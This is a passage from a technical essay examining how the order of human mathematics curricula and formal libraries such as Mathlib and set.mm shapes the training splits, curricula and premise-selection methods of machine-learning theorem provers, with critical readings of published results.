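*MathCAMPS* (Mishra, Poesia and colleagues, 2024) compares the order in which a language model learns skills with the order in a school curriculum. It tests saved copies of a model called Pythia 12B, from different points in its training, on generated problems for 44 skills in the Common Core, a curriculum that most American states use from kindergarten onwards. After 28,000 training steps, the model did best at adding and subtracting within 5, a kindergarten skill. After 57,000 steps, two first-grade skills had caught up. But about halfway through training, it started to become proficient at evaluating powers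 such as squares and cubes, which American students learn in sixth grade. Only seven of the 44 skills ever reached 30% accuracy, too few to establish an order for the curriculum as a whole. Because language models learn from human writing, agreement with the curriculum wouldn't show that an order comes from the mathematics, but disagreement can still show that human material doesn't guarantee a human order.

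*LittleLearner* (2026) describes a stricter test, using a model whose training data covers only what children learn up to fifth grade. The researchers tested it on chains of Common Core skills in which each skill is a prerequisite for the next. The model's skills developed in orders that didn't match the human curriculum, and so did those of a comparison model trained on unfiltered data. The researchers warn against treating their model as "a digital 12-year-old".

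## How do training splits and schedules pass the order on to a prover?

The LittleLearner model trained on school material but didn't acquire its skills in school order. Similarly, a prover may not learn results in the order a library stores them. Much depends on its trainers, who decide which earlier results it may use for each theorem, which proofs it trains on and when it sees them.

### Each theorem comes with a snapshot of the library

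A proof in Mathlib can use only accessible premises, which are those that come earlier in the same file or in imported files. Yang, Swope and colleagues (2023), in *LeanDojo*, applied the same rule to their prover. Their software works out each theorem's accessible premises from Mathlib's files and import statements. On average, 33,160 of the 130,262 premises in their version of Mathlib were accessible to each theorem, or about a quarter. The average would be about half if Mathlib were one long file, but it is lower because many files don't import one another.

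In the toy library, the accessible premises depend on how the author stores the theorems:

| Storage | Accessible to zero_add | Accessible to succ_add | Accessible to add_comm |
|---|---|---|---|
| One file, zero_add first | zero, succ, add | zero, succ, add, zero_add | all five other items |
| One file, succ_add first | zero, succ, add, succ_add | zero, succ, add | all five other items |
| Four files | zero, succ, add | zero, succ, add | all five other items |

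The proofs are the same in all three cases, and neither zero_add nor succ_add uses the other. But in a single file, whichever of the two comes second has the first among its accessible premises. The training problem for the second theorem therefore reflects an order that the author chose and the proofs don't require. With four files, the author never chooses an order for the two theorems, so the training problems don't reflect one.

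Wang and Deng (2020), in *Learning to Prove Theorems by Learning to Generate Theorems*, built a problem of this kind from each of the 27,218 theorems in their version of set.mm. In the problem for the theorem at position i, the prover must prove that theorem, with the axioms and theorems 1 to i − 1 as known facts. The number of known theorems in a problem gives the position of its target, so the data preserves the order of set.mm even if the problems are shuffled.

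Wang and Deng say the prover has the same known facts as the mathematicians who first proved the theorem. This is only roughly true, because contributors can insert new theorems in the middle of set.mm. Each problem uses the library as people have arranged it, which may differ from how it looked when the proof was written.

A prover doesn't necessarily receive the order of its data as input. Wang and Deng trained an existing Metamath prover, Holophrasm, in which a neural network scores the known theorems to find one for the next step of a proof. The network takes each theorem's symbols as input but not its position, so the order affects which theorems it can choose from but not how it processes them.

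Yang and colleagues measured how much this restriction helps the retriever in their prover, ReProver. The retriever is a neural network that ranks premises by how useful they are likely to be. With the restriction, its first ten suggestions on one test set included 38.4% of the premises in the human proofs, compared with 36.2% when it chose from the whole of Mathlib. On a harder test set, the figures were 27.6% and 23.1%. Knowing what comes earlier in the library helped a little because it ruled out three quarters of the candidates.

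How people group results into files also affected training. The retriever learned by comparing useful premises with useless ones, and Yang and colleagues took some of the useless ones from the same file as the useful ones. These are harder to tell from useful premises because a file usually covers a single subject. Without them, the 38.4% fell to 33.1%, and the 27.6% to 25.7%.

### Which proofs go into training

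Researchers hold some theorems out of training to test whether a prover can do more than repeat its training material. How they choose these theorems determines whether the prover can learn from proofs that come after them in the library.

| Split | Theorems in the test set | What training proofs can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Random | a random selection | later uses of a test theorem, and proofs almost identical to its own |
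| Chronological | everything after a cut-off point | nothing from after the cut-off |
| Held-out files or projects | everything in the chosen files | uses of a test theorem in later files |
| New premises | theorems whose proofs use a premise that no training proof uses | later uses of a test theorem |
| Depth | everything above a chosen depth | nothing that depends on a test theorem |

Of these, only the chronological split follows the order that people chose. Suppose the toy library is one file and the cut-off comes after the fourth item. If the author put zero_add before succ_add, the prover trains on zero_add and is tested on succ_add, and the opposite order swaps them. A depth split would put both in the same set in either case, because both have depth 2.

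Most of the experiments below date from 2016 to 2024, so their success rates are a poor guide to what provers can do today, but they are still useful for comparing splits.

### Random splits and later proofs

Wang and Deng split their set.mm problems at random into 21,786 for training, 2,712 for validation (checking progress during development) and 2,720 for testing. On average, about half of the training proofs come later in the file than a given test theorem.

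Some of these later proofs may cite the test theorem. Wang and Deng acknowledge that a test theorem can also be a known fact in a training problem. They consider this fair because the prover is given only the theorem's statement, which doesn't reveal how to prove it. But the later proof shows how the theorem can be used. If add_comm is in the training set and succ_add is in the test set, the prover can learn that succ_add helps to prove commutativity before it has to prove succ_add itself. The library's author may have had this use in mind when proving succ_add, but no earlier proof in the library would have shown it.

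A random split can also leave a test theorem's exact proof in the training set. Yang and colleagues illustrate this with three lemmas from Mathlib's file on quaternions, which are numbers with four components. The first, conj_mul, describes how an operation called conjugation acts on a product. The next two are slight variations with identical proofs, which rewrite the goal using conj_mul and the fact that conjugating twice changes nothing. If one variation is in the training set, a prover can prove the other by copying its proof. Such blocks of similar lemmas are common, so Yang and colleagues argue that random splits had made earlier provers look better than they were.

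In *DeepMath*, Alemi, Chollet and colleagues (2016) trained neural networks to rank premises for 32,524 theorems from the library of the proof assistant Mizar. The library is fully ordered, with its 1,147 articles in chronological order and the theorems within each article in sequence. Alemi and colleagues nevertheless set aside a random 10% of the theorems for validation and testing. When they tested a theorem, they offered only earlier statements as premises, but the networks had trained on proofs from the whole library. The researchers acknowledged that later proofs might therefore guide the choice of premises for an earlier theorem.

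Alemi and colleagues had some reason to think that this didn't matter much. Earlier researchers had tested a simpler method, k-nearest neighbours, which finds the theorems most similar to the goal and suggests the premises of their proofs. In cross-validation, they divided the theorems into ten parts and tested the method on each part after it had learned from the other nine. In incremental evaluation, they went through the library in order and let the method learn only from proofs before the current theorem. Alemi and colleagues report that the two tests gave similar results, as long as theorems served as premises only for later ones. They didn't repeat the comparison with their own networks.

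This result suggests that later proofs add little to what a method can learn from earlier ones. It doesn't rule out copying, because incremental evaluation also allows it. When the method reaches the third quaternion lemma, it has already seen the identical proof of the second. A single cut-off point would prevent most copying of this kind, because it would put similar lemmas on both sides only if it fell inside their block.

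Even a chronological split fails if the prover has already been trained on the later proofs. Many recent provers start from a language model trained on a large part of the web, including public copies of formal libraries. Yang and colleagues warn that the training data for GPT-4, one of the models they tested, may have included proofs from their test set that were on GitHub.

### Testing with new premises

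To prevent copying, Yang and colleagues created a split called novel_premises, in which every test proof must use at least one premise that no training proof uses. The two similar quaternion lemmas both use conj_mul, so if one is in the training set, conj_mul doesn't count as new for the other.

This split doesn't follow the library's order. By the arrows in the toy library's table, `add_comm` could be the test theorem, because no other proof uses `zero_add` or `succ_add`. But `zero_add` and `succ_add` could also form the test set, with `add_comm` in training, because `add_comm` has no arrow to `add`. The prover would then train on the library's last theorem and be tested on the two before it.

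Yang and colleagues drew both splits from the same 98,734 theorems and set aside 2,000 for testing in each. They gave each prover one attempt of up to ten minutes per theorem. The table shows the percentage of test theorems proved.

| Prover | Random split | novel_premises |
|---|---|---|
| tidy, a Mathlib tactic without machine learning | 23.8 | 5.3 |
| GPT-4 | 29.0 | 7.4 |
| ReProver without its retriever | 47.6 | 23.2 |
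| ReProver | 51.2 | 26.3 |

ReProver's success rate fell by almost half on the stricter novel_premises split. The success rate of tidy, which isn't trained, fell even more steeply in relative terms, from 23.8% to 5.3%, so the theorems in that test set must be harder for reasons unrelated to copying. One likely reason is that every proof there needs a premise, whereas a random test set includes theorems that a prover can settle with a general-purpose tactic alone. The comparison doesn't show how much of ReProver's drop came from harder theorems and how much from the lack of proofs to copy.

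### Holding out whole files or projects

A researcher can also assign whole files to training or testing, which would put the three quaternion lemmas on the same side of the split. Later files in the training set could still cite lemmas from a test file, unless the researcher chose test files that no other file imports. Mathlib had 1,433 such files in February 2026.

Holding out a whole project is stricter still. Yang and colleagues tested ReProver on two collections outside Mathlib. It proved 26.5% of the problems in MiniF2F, which come mainly from mathematics competitions, and 13.8% of those in ProofNet, which come from undergraduate textbooks. Mathlib's proofs don't cite these problems, so a prover trained on Mathlib can't have seen later uses of them. The success rates aren't directly comparable with those on Mathlib because the problems differ in kind.

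*FVEL* describes a dataset of 29,125 lemmas from the Isabelle proofs about seL4. It splits most of them at random into training, validation and ordinary test sets, and holds out another 852 from three sessions (groups of files) as a "test-hard" set. The paper describes these lemmas as lying at higher depths in the dependency graph, where fewer other theories import them.

The dataset's own statistics contradict the claim about depth. The average depth is 31.5 for the test-hard set, compared with 73.7 for the training set and 74.0 for the ordinary test set. Its lemmas also have shorter proofs, averaging 5.5 steps instead of 8.1. The test-hard set is better described as a test on held-out sessions than as a depth split.

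| Model | Ordinary test, before and after training | Test-hard, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 2.4% to 6.9% | 2.2% to 5.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.6% to 8.2% | 3.2% to 7.5% |

Training helped almost as much on the held-out sessions as on the random selection. If the benefit had come mainly from copying from neighbouring lemmas, the gap should have been wider. But the trained models proved at most 88 lemmas in either set, so the evidence is weak.

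A true depth split would train the prover on everything up to a chosen depth and test it on everything above that depth. In the toy library, it could train the prover on zero_add and succ_add and test it on add_comm. No training proof could cite a test theorem, because every arrow leads to a smaller depth. Unlike a chronological split, a depth split would use only the part of the order that the dependencies determine. It would also mix early and late material. In Euclid's *Elements*, it could put the theorem about primes in the training set and the much earlier Pythagorean theorem in the test set.

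### LeanAgent: from easy repositories to hard ones

A split determines which proofs a prover learns from, and a schedule determines when it sees them. *LeanAgent* (Kumarappan, Tiwari and colleagues, 2024) tested a schedule that runs from easy to hard. The system starts with ReProver's retriever and trains it further on one Lean project after another, going through each project's data once. The first series contained 14 projects, including competition problems, an interactive textbook and work towards a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. This training does not change the part of ReProver that writes the proof steps.

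Kumarappan and colleagues define the complexity of a theorem as

complexity = e^S

where S is the number of steps in its proof. They chose an exponential because the number of possible proofs grows rapidly with length. A theorem counts as easy if its complexity is in the lowest third of all theorems in all the projects, and the project with the most easy theorems comes first.

The exponential has no effect on this order. Since e^S increases whenever S does, the lowest third by complexity is also the lowest third by number of steps.

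The schedule also depends heavily on size, because it ranks projects by their number of easy theorems, not by the proportion that are easy. Kumarappan and colleagues list the number of theorems in each project, including those in the libraries it depends on. Sorting the 14 projects by this number, largest first, gives almost the same order as the easy-first schedule. Only two of the 91 pairs of projects are ordered differently, so Kendall's τ is (89 − 2)/91, or about 0.96.

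Kumarappan and colleagues also trained the same system on the same 14 projects in order of popularity on GitHub. After each project, they checked how well the retriever still found premises for earlier ones. Its success rate on an earlier project fell from its best by an average of 0.85 percentage points with the easy-first schedule and 6.53 points with the popularity order. The order of training therefore seems to affect how much a retriever forgets, although this experiment can't separate the effects of difficulty and size.

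They also counted how many missing proofs LeanAgent could supply. Lean users write "sorry" in place of a proof they haven't finished, and the three projects in this comparison contained 360 such gaps. LeanAgent tried to fill them during training and again afterwards.

| Project | Gaps | Easy first, during training | Easy first, total | Popularity order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics in Lean (textbook) | 29 | 14 | 21 | 16 |
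| SciLean (scientific computing) | 294 | 22 | 27 | 25 |
| PFR (a conjecture in combinatorics) | 37 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| All three | 360 | 37 | 49 | 41 |

With the easy-first schedule, the system filled 49 gaps, compared with 41 for the popularity order. But Kumarappan and colleagues don't make clear whether the popularity version also had a second round of attempts. If it didn't, the fair comparison leaves out the easy-first schedule's second round, and the popularity order did better, with 41 gaps filled to 37.

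Another of their comparisons has a similar weakness. A version of ReProver trained on all 23 projects at once filled 133 gaps in them, compared with 155 for LeanAgent. The order of the material was not the only difference, since LeanAgent also trained in separate stages and had additional attempts at most projects.

### CuDIP: from the ends of proofs to their beginnings

*CuDIP* (Shi, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) sorts individual proof states instead of projects. A proof state is what remains to be proved at some point in a proof, and its difficulty is the number of tactics the known proof still needs from there. A proof with three tactics provides three states, with difficulties 3, 2 and 1.

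The prover first trains on the whole dataset, so it has already seen every state when the schedule begins. It then goes through the states again in rounds, starting with difficulty 1. In each round it proposes several tactics for a state, and a search program tries to complete the proof after each one. The score of tactic t in state s is

score(t | s) = successful attempts / all attempts

Suppose eight attempts follow each of two tactics. Six succeed after the first tactic and two after the second, so the scores are 0.75 and 0.25. If the difference exceeds a set threshold, the two tactics form a training pair, and the prover learns to prefer the first. Because these searches are slow, Shi and colleagues run them on only some states and train a second model to estimate the remaining scores.

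The first round of training contains only the final steps of proofs. The prover then works backwards through each proof, regardless of the theorem's position in the library. It may therefore see the final step of a deep theorem in measure theory before the first step of a simple lemma about natural numbers.

The resulting prover solved 38.5% of the problems in MiniF2F and 12.7% of those in ProofNet, more than the provers Shi and colleagues used for comparison. These figures reflect the effects of both the schedule and learning from pairs of tactics.

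### Proof length is a poor guide to library order

LeanAgent and CuDIP both measure difficulty by proof length, and neither uses a theorem's position in the library. Length and position can give very different orders. For example, set.mm's proof of 2 + 2 = 4 is short because it can cite so much earlier work, so a schedule based on length would put it early, although thousands of other statements come before it in the library.

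Many theorems also have proofs of the same length. In the seL4 data from *FVEL*, 12,089 of the 29,125 lemmas have one-step proofs, so a schedule based on length would treat them all as equally easy, whatever their depth.

Kumarappan and colleagues considered sorting theorems by their dependencies but decided against it, arguing that a theorem that depends on many simple results may be easy to prove, while one that depends on only a few may be very hard. That is a fair objection to using dependencies to measure difficulty, but a dependency order could still help by letting the prover study each premise before seeing a proof that uses it. Kumarappan and colleagues also admit that proof length is an unreliable sign of difficulty, because LeanAgent sometimes found short proofs of hard theorems.

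### How provers train now

Newer provers rely less on the human proofs in a library. Their developers usually start with a language model already trained on large amounts of text and code, and train it further on formal proofs, many of them written by machines. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the prover attempts many problems and learns from the proofs that Lean accepts. DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, an early example, solved 63.5% of MiniF2F's test problems in 2024, according to Kumarappan and colleagues. LeanAgent solved 38.1%, though under different conditions.

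In reinforcement learning, a useful schedule depends on what the prover can currently do. The prover learns little from problems it always or never solves, so developers have reason to choose problems of intermediate difficulty. Library order plays no direct role in this choice, but it can still affect training indirectly, through the premises that proofs cite and through library files in the base model's pretraining data, which present theorems in the order their authors chose.

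### Measuring the effect of library order

None of these experiments compares training in library order with training on the same theorems in shuffled order, so they don't measure how library order affects a trained prover. The closest result is from Poesia and Goodman's second agent, which learned algebra faster when its problems came in a recovered order, but those problems came from a school course, not a library.

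A controlled experiment could use set.mm, since it has a single full order. Researchers would train identical provers on the same proofs for the same number of steps, changing only the schedule:

| Schedule | What it keeps |
|---|---|
| The order of the file | dependencies and the maintainers' choices |
| A random order that respects dependencies | dependencies only |
| A completely shuffled order | neither |

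If the second prover did better than the third, it would show that following the dependencies helps a machine learn. If the first did better than the second, it would show that the maintainers' choices help too. The researchers would have to repeat each run several times with different random starting points, and use several random orders for the second and third schedules, because a single order might do well by luck. They would also need to start from untrained models, since a model pretrained on web text that included set.mm would already have been exposed to its order.

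## How do premise-selection graphs pass the order on?

Shuffling a prover's training proofs doesn't hide the library's structure if the prover also relies on a premise selector. Some recent selectors take the arrows of the dependency graph as input. Those arrows come from the definitions and proofs that people wrote, so part of the human arrangement directly affects how these selectors rank premises.

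### Recall@K

Researchers usually score a selector by Recall@K, the share of the correct premises that appear among its first K suggestions. Let P(q) be the set of premises in the library's own proof of theorem q, and let Top_K(q) be the first K suggestions. Then

Recall@K(q) = |Top_K(q) ∩ P(q)| / |P(q)|

where the bars count the items in a set. The published figure is an average over all test theorems.

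In the toy library, the proof of add_comm uses zero_add and succ_add. Suppose a selector ranks the five candidates as succ_add, add, zero, zero_add, succ. Recall@1 and Recall@2 are both 1/2, because succ_add is the only one of the two premises in the top two. Recall@4 is 1, because the top four include both. No selector could have a Recall@1 above 1/2 here, since one suggestion can't include two premises.

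Two other measures appear below. Precision@K is the number of correct suggestions divided by K, which is 1/2 here for K = 4. The reciprocal rank is 1 divided by the position of the first correct suggestion. It is 1 here and would be 1/2 if add came first and succ_add second.

### Four routes from the library to the ranking

The simplest way a premise selector passes on the library's order is by limiting which premises it considers. *Premise Selection for a Lean Hammer* (Zhu, Clune and colleagues, 2025) describes LeanHammer, the first general-purpose hammer for Lean. A hammer fills in small gaps in a proof by selecting premises, translating them and the goal into the language of an external prover, and turning any proof the prover finds into one that Lean can check. LeanHammer's selector converts the goal and each premise into lists of numbers and ranks the premises by how similar their lists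 are to the goal's. It compares text and doesn't use the dependency graph, but it considers only accessible premises, so the order of the library determines which candidates it can rank.

On 500 test theorems from Mathlib, the selector's Recall@32 was 72.7%, compared with 38.7% for a retrained ReProver. Part of this gap arises because ReProver is trained to predict the premises of the next tactic, while LeanHammer is trained to predict those of the whole proof. The filter probably contributes little, since it improved ReProver's suggestions only slightly.

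Selectors can also use how close a fact is to the goal in the library. MaSh, which Daniel Kühlwein and others built in 2013 for Isabelle's hammer, Sledgehammer, learned from past proofs and also favoured facts close to the goal in Isabelle's files. This is sensible because authors often prove a lemma just before they need it. A modern selector can instead get information about nearness from text. For *Lean Finder*, a search engine for Mathlib, Lu, Emond and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o describe each statement in plain language. They gave GPT-4o neighbouring statements as context, so a description may reflect where its statement stands in the library.

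A third route is citation frequency. A premise that many training proofs cite is a good guess for the next proof too. Frequency depends partly on position, because only later declarations can cite a declaration, so earlier ones have more chances to be cited. Some premises are so common that suggesting them is useless, so Zhu and colleagues removed 479 basic theorems of logic from LeanHammer's candidates.

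Finally, a selector can pass information along the arrows of the dependency graph, a technique called message passing. Suppose the author of the toy library keeps it in one file and swaps zero_add and succ_add, which don't depend on each other. The swap affects the four routes differently:

| Route | What the selector uses | Effect of the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate filter | what comes before the goal | different candidates |
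| Nearness | distance from the goal in the files | different distances |
| Frequency | number of training proofs that cite a premise | none |
| Message passing | arrows between declarations | none |

The graph's arrows are the same in every topological order, so frequency and message passing can't pass on the part of the order that the dependencies leave free. Frequency would depend on that part if the selector counted only proofs that come before the goal. Frequency and message passing can pass on people's choices of definitions and proofs.

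### Message passing in Lean

In a simplified version of message passing, every declaration has a number, and each round adds to it the average of the numbers of the declarations it uses. If zero starts with 1, succ with 3, add with 4 and zero_add with 5, then after one round add has 4 + (1 + 3)/2 = 6 and zero_add has 5 + 4 = 9. After two rounds, zero_add has 9 + 6 = 15, which includes contributions from zero and succ, two arrows away.

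In *Combining Textual and Structural Information for Premise Selection in Lean*, Petrovčič, Narváez and Todorovski (2025) applied two such rounds to the lists of numbers that ReProver produces from text. Their network learns how much weight to give each kind of arrow, such as an arrow from a theorem's assumptions or from its conclusion. They left out arrows that come from proofs because those would have revealed the answers. Information flows only from earlier declarations to later ones. They used the import graph only to filter the candidates during testing, not as an input to the network.

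They compared the result with ReProver on the random split of the LeanDojo data:

| Measure | ReProver | With the graph network | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall@1 | 13.42% | 17.98% | 34% |
| Recall@10 | 39.60% | 50.04% | 26% |
| Mean reciprocal rank | 0.328 | 0.410 | 25% |

The gain of about 25% that the paper announces is therefore relative. In absolute terms, Recall@10 rose by about 10 percentage points.

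The graph may not have caused the improvement. When Petrovčič and colleagues removed the arrows between premises, a single network's Recall@10 rose from 48.5% to 49.3%. When they instead removed the arrows between proof states and premises, it rose to 50.0%. They acknowledge that their training method may explain the gain, since it contrasts the correct premises with every other premise in the library, while ReProver's uses a small sample. They also averaged six networks for the main result. They didn't test a version without any arrows, so the experiment is weak evidence that dependencies help.

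### DAPS: the graph

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave the graph a much larger role in DAPS ("dependency-aware premise selector"). They argue that selectors based on text favour popular, basic declarations and miss rare ones that a prover doesn't already know. A rare lemma may have a short or unfamiliar statement, but its neighbours in the graph can still show what it is about.

Their graph of Mathlib has over 275,000 nodes and 6.5 million arrows. Fewer than 10% of the arrows lead to theorems and lemmas, while about 60% lead to classes, instances and the items Lean generates from them. A class is a general notion, such as "ring", that can have many instances. Most of the graph therefore records how Mathlib's contributors organized algebraic structures, rather than which theorems help prove others.

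The top 10% of nodes receive 56% of all incoming arrows. Chen and colleagues calculated this share from the average for each node category, and note that the true distribution is even more uneven. On average, a class receives 348 arrows and a theorem receives about five.

### DAPS: the neighbourhood encoder

DAPS first converts each candidate's text, including its name, statement and proof, into a list of numbers. It then collects the declarations within two arrows of the candidate, in either direction. From these it takes up to 300 at random, scores them with a small neural network and keeps the best 64. It adds several features to the text of the candidate and each remaining neighbour:

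- **type**, such as theorem, definition or class
- **hop**, the number of arrows between the neighbour and the candidate (0, 1 or 2)
- **degree**, the numbers of incoming and outgoing arrows
- **local position**, a code for the neighbour's place within the sampled part of the graph

Another small network merges the features with the text, and DAPS ranks candidates by their similarity to the goal.

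In the toy library, zero_add has one incoming and one outgoing arrow. Its neighbours are add and add_comm at one hop, and zero, succ and succ_add at two. The same is true of succ_add, with the two names exchanged. Nothing in the graph distinguishes the two theorems, so DAPS would have to distinguish them by their text.

### DAPS: training on groups of premises

Most proofs need several premises, so DAPS trains on many correct premises of a theorem together. Let P⁺ be a set of correct premises for theorem q, P⁻ a set of wrong ones, and s(q, p) the similarity between q and premise p. Training reduces

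L = −(1/|P⁺|) Σ log [ exp(s(q, p)/τ) / Σ′ exp(s(q, p′)/τ) ]

where the first sum covers the correct premises p, the second covers all premises p′ in either set, and τ is a constant that controls how much small differences in similarity matter.

For example, suppose two correct premises and one wrong one have exponentials of 6, 3 and 1. Their shares of the total are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so L = −(log 0.6 + log 0.3)/2 ≈ 0.86. If the two correct premises had 4.5 each, L would fall to about 0.80. The selector therefore does better by scoring both correct premises fairly high than by favouring one.

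The wrong premises restore part of the order that the arrows leave out. For each theorem, up to 30 of them come from declarations that appear earlier in its own file or in imported files. In the toy library, whichever of zero_add and succ_add comes first can be a wrong premise for the other.

### DAPS: human-written blueprints

After training on Mathlib, DAPS trains further on blueprints, which are plans for formalizing large pieces of mathematics. A blueprint's authors write definitions and theorems in ordinary mathematical language, mark which ones depend on which, and gradually add the Lean versions. Chen and colleagues collected 53 blueprint graphs with 3,805 nodes and 4,651 arrows. About 28% of the nodes had no Lean version yet.

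People chose the arrows in a blueprint more directly than those in Mathlib, where Lean adds many that nobody typed. A blueprint's arrows show what its authors considered worth mentioning, and it has only 1.2 arrows per node, compared with about 24 in Mathlib. Blueprints resemble a reading plan more closely than Mathlib does, but their authors wrote them to divide up the work on a proof and expected mostly fellow experts to read them.

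### How well DAPS finds premises

Chen and colleagues retrained LeanHammer's selector on their own Mathlib data and compared its Recall@16 with that of DAPS on four tests:

| Test | LeanHammer | DAPS |
|---|---|---|
| Mathlib theorems chosen at random | 61.13% | 66.01% |
| Mathlib files held out of training | 67.33% | 78.74% |
| Competition-style and synthetic problems | 1.98% | 13.84% |
| Blueprints | 31.36% | 42.21% |

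The improvement on held-out files was 11.41 percentage points, and it was largest for rare premises. Among premises that only one test theorem uses, DAPS placed 50.1% in its first 32 suggestions and LeanHammer placed 39.4%. For the most common premises, the figures were 91.6% and 89.3%. Repeated runs gave almost the same overall results, but they all used the same test files. A Mathlib file has about 40 declarations on average, so the 1,000 test theorems probably come from only about 25 files.

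The blueprint test favours DAPS because Chen and colleagues trained it on other nodes from the same blueprints but retrained the competing selectors only on Mathlib. They also give no blueprint result for DAPS before this extra training, so its effect is unknown.

One of the paper's own examples makes the sevenfold improvement on competition-style problems less impressive. For the theorem cos(x − y) = cos x cos y + sin x sin y, all ten of DAPS's first suggestions concern general properties of the real numbers, such as the instance that defines subtraction. None involves sine or cosine, while LeanHammer's first ten include both. DAPS still has the higher Recall@32, with 4 of the 16 recorded premises against LeanHammer's 3, because the recorded premises include instances that Lean normally supplies without help. Suggesting those instances does little to help a prover.

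### How much comes from the structure?

Chen and colleagues also removed or replaced parts of DAPS and measured Recall@32 again:

| Version | Random theorems | Held-out files | Competition-style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full DAPS | 79.6% | 89.3% | 24.4% |
| No structural features | 56.3% | 43.9% | 5.5% |
| A random graph instead of Mathlib's | 28.9% | 32.6% | 6.8% |
| One hop, outgoing arrows only | 39.8% | 42.1% | 19.8% |
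| One correct premise at a time in training | 56.5% | 56.0% | 15.3% |

Removing the structural features lowers DAPS's score on held-out files by 45 points, which Chen and colleagues take as evidence that the graph drives most of the gain. But the version without them is a poor text-based selector. LeanHammer, which also uses only text, reaches 77.8% on the same test. A good text-based selector therefore finds most of what DAPS finds, and the benefit of the graph is probably closer to 11 points than to 45. Even those 11 points include the effects of a different text encoder and a different training objective. Changing the objective alone lowers the score by 33 points, which supports Petrovčič and colleagues' suspicion that training methods matter as much as graphs.

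The random graph is a control that keeps the method the same but removes the information in the true graph. On held-out files, it did worse than using no structural features, so false neighbours do harm. The true graph with only one hop of outgoing arrows also did slightly worse than that baseline on these files. DAPS evidently needs the second hop, the incoming arrows, or both.

Incoming arrows may also leak answers. They lead to a candidate from the declarations that use it, so a test theorem could appear among the neighbours of its own premises. Chen and colleagues kept the test theorems out of training, but they don't say whether they also deleted those theorems' arrows from the graph. If the arrows remained, DAPS could have used them to identify some of the correct premises. The results in the table are consistent with a leak. Without incoming arrows and second hops, recall fell by half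 or more on the two Mathlib tests but by only 4.5 points on competition-style problems, which aren't in Mathlib's graph. On the other hand, a leak should have made premises with few users very easy to find, and DAPS missed half of those that only one test theorem uses. Repeating the test without the test theorems' arrows would show whether a leak affected the results.

### Predicting premises is different from learning a teaching order

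If the whole improvement does come from the graph, it would show that structure made by people helps to predict which premises people use. A selector can make these predictions without learning anything about the order in which people learn mathematics.

The arrows give DAPS no information about how far a declaration is from the beginning of the library. DAPS's features extend only two hops, so a theorem at depth 10 and one at depth 80 can have neighbourhoods of the same shape. The arrows also don't indicate which of two unrelated subjects comes first. File order affects training through the choice of wrong premises, but nobody has tested whether DAPS retains any information about that order.

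The structure that helps premise selection is sometimes the reverse of a teaching order. One test theorem is that if a < b and c < d, then a + c < b + d. DAPS placed five of the theorem's six recorded premises in its first ten suggestions, while LeanHammer found none of them in 32 suggestions. DAPS's list also included the corresponding facts about multiplication. Chen and colleagues explain DAPS's success by the link between the additive theorem and its multiplicative counterpart. By convention, Mathlib's contributors generate the additive theorem from the multiplicative one, although schoolchildren learn addition first.

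Researchers could test directly for a teaching order by training a simple classifier to predict, from DAPS's vectors, which of two theorems comes first in textbooks. Neither theorem in a pair should depend on the other, even indirectly. The version of DAPS with a random graph would be a suitable control. If the classifier did better with the real graph, DAPS's vectors would contain information about teaching order that the text alone doesn't reveal.

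### Scoring machines against human proofs

Recall@K is also partly circular as a measure of usefulness. The graph and the correct answers come from the same library, so a selector scores well by reproducing the habits of the library's contributors. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they use one reference proof per theorem and may undercount premises that would work in another proof.

LeanHammer and a human author proved one direction of a theorem differently. For integers, the theorem is that y equals the greatest common divisor of x and y, up to sign, exactly when y divides x. The human proof uses the fact that y divides the greatest common divisor, which divides x. LeanHammer instead used a lemma that two numbers that differ only in sign divide the same numbers. The lemma was sixth in its list of suggestions and led to a valid proof, but Recall@K would give no credit for it because the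 human author didn't use it.

A less circular test is to give the premises to a prover and count the theorems it proves. Zhu and colleagues did this with four variants of LeanHammer, counting a theorem as proved if any variant succeeded. LeanHammer proved 16.9% of the Mathlib test theorems without selected premises, 33.3% with its selector's suggestions, and 43.0% with the premises used in the human proofs. Human choices of premises are therefore useful to a prover, and so is a selector that imitates them.

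The premises humans use aren't always the best choices for a machine. Zhu and colleagues tested LeanHammer on theorems from the project to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem. One variant, which doesn't call the external prover, proved 39.4% of them with the selector's suggestions and 30.3% with the human premises. The difference appears to be three theorems, so it may be chance, but the human premises would have ranked first on Recall@K by definition.

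Chen and colleagues tested DAPS with two language models that write whole Lean proofs. They gave each model 16 premises for every problem in MiniF2F and counted a problem as solved if any of four attempts succeeded:

| Source of premises | Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.90% | 48.23% |
| LeanHammer | 48.93% | 49.19% |
| LeanExplore, a search engine for Lean | 52.36% | 48.72% |
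| DAPS | 54.03% | 49.06% |

Better recall doesn't reliably lead to more proofs. DAPS raised the first model's success rate by about four percentage points, or roughly ten problems, but it raised the second model's by less than one point, and LeanHammer did slightly better there. On Mathlib, LeanHammer had the second-best recall, after DAPS and far ahead of the rest, yet the first model proved fewer problems with its suggestions than with no premises.

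Four general-purpose language models also received premises and wrote proofs in ordinary language for olympiad problems. All four got their best grades with premises from DAPS, by margins of 1% to 11% over the next-best selector. The comparison didn't include a run without premises, so it can't show whether Lean premises helped these models at all.

Counting proofs doesn't completely remove human influence. The models had learned from human writing, and every premise came from a library that people built, so a familiar lemma might help the models more than an equally good one that no person would have thought to state.

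## What is left of the order after identifiers are scrambled?

A language model may recognize a lemma partly by its name. Anyone who knows some algebra can guess what a theorem called add_comm is about. Someone who wanted a prover to learn less about people might therefore start with identifier scrambling, which replaces every name in a library with a meaningless one. If add becomes k9d in one place, it must become k9d everywhere, or the proofs will stop working.

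Scrambling removes what the names tell a reader, but it leaves the order of the results exactly as it was.

### Renaming and the dependency graph

Let π(a) be the new name of declaration a. No two declarations get the same new name, and each renamed proof cites the new names of whatever the old proof cited. Hence

a uses b exactly when π(a) uses π(b)

This makes π a graph isomorphism, a one-to-one matching between two graphs that preserves every arrow. Anything that depends only on the arrows is therefore the same in both libraries.

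Each declaration keeps its depth and its number of incoming and outgoing arrows in the dependency graph. A declaration that used nothing still uses nothing, so it stays at depth 0, and the same argument then applies to depth 1, depth 2 and so on. Each declaration also depends, directly or indirectly, on the same items under new names. A list that puts every premise before the results that use it still does so after renaming, so the scrambled library has the same valid orders as the original.

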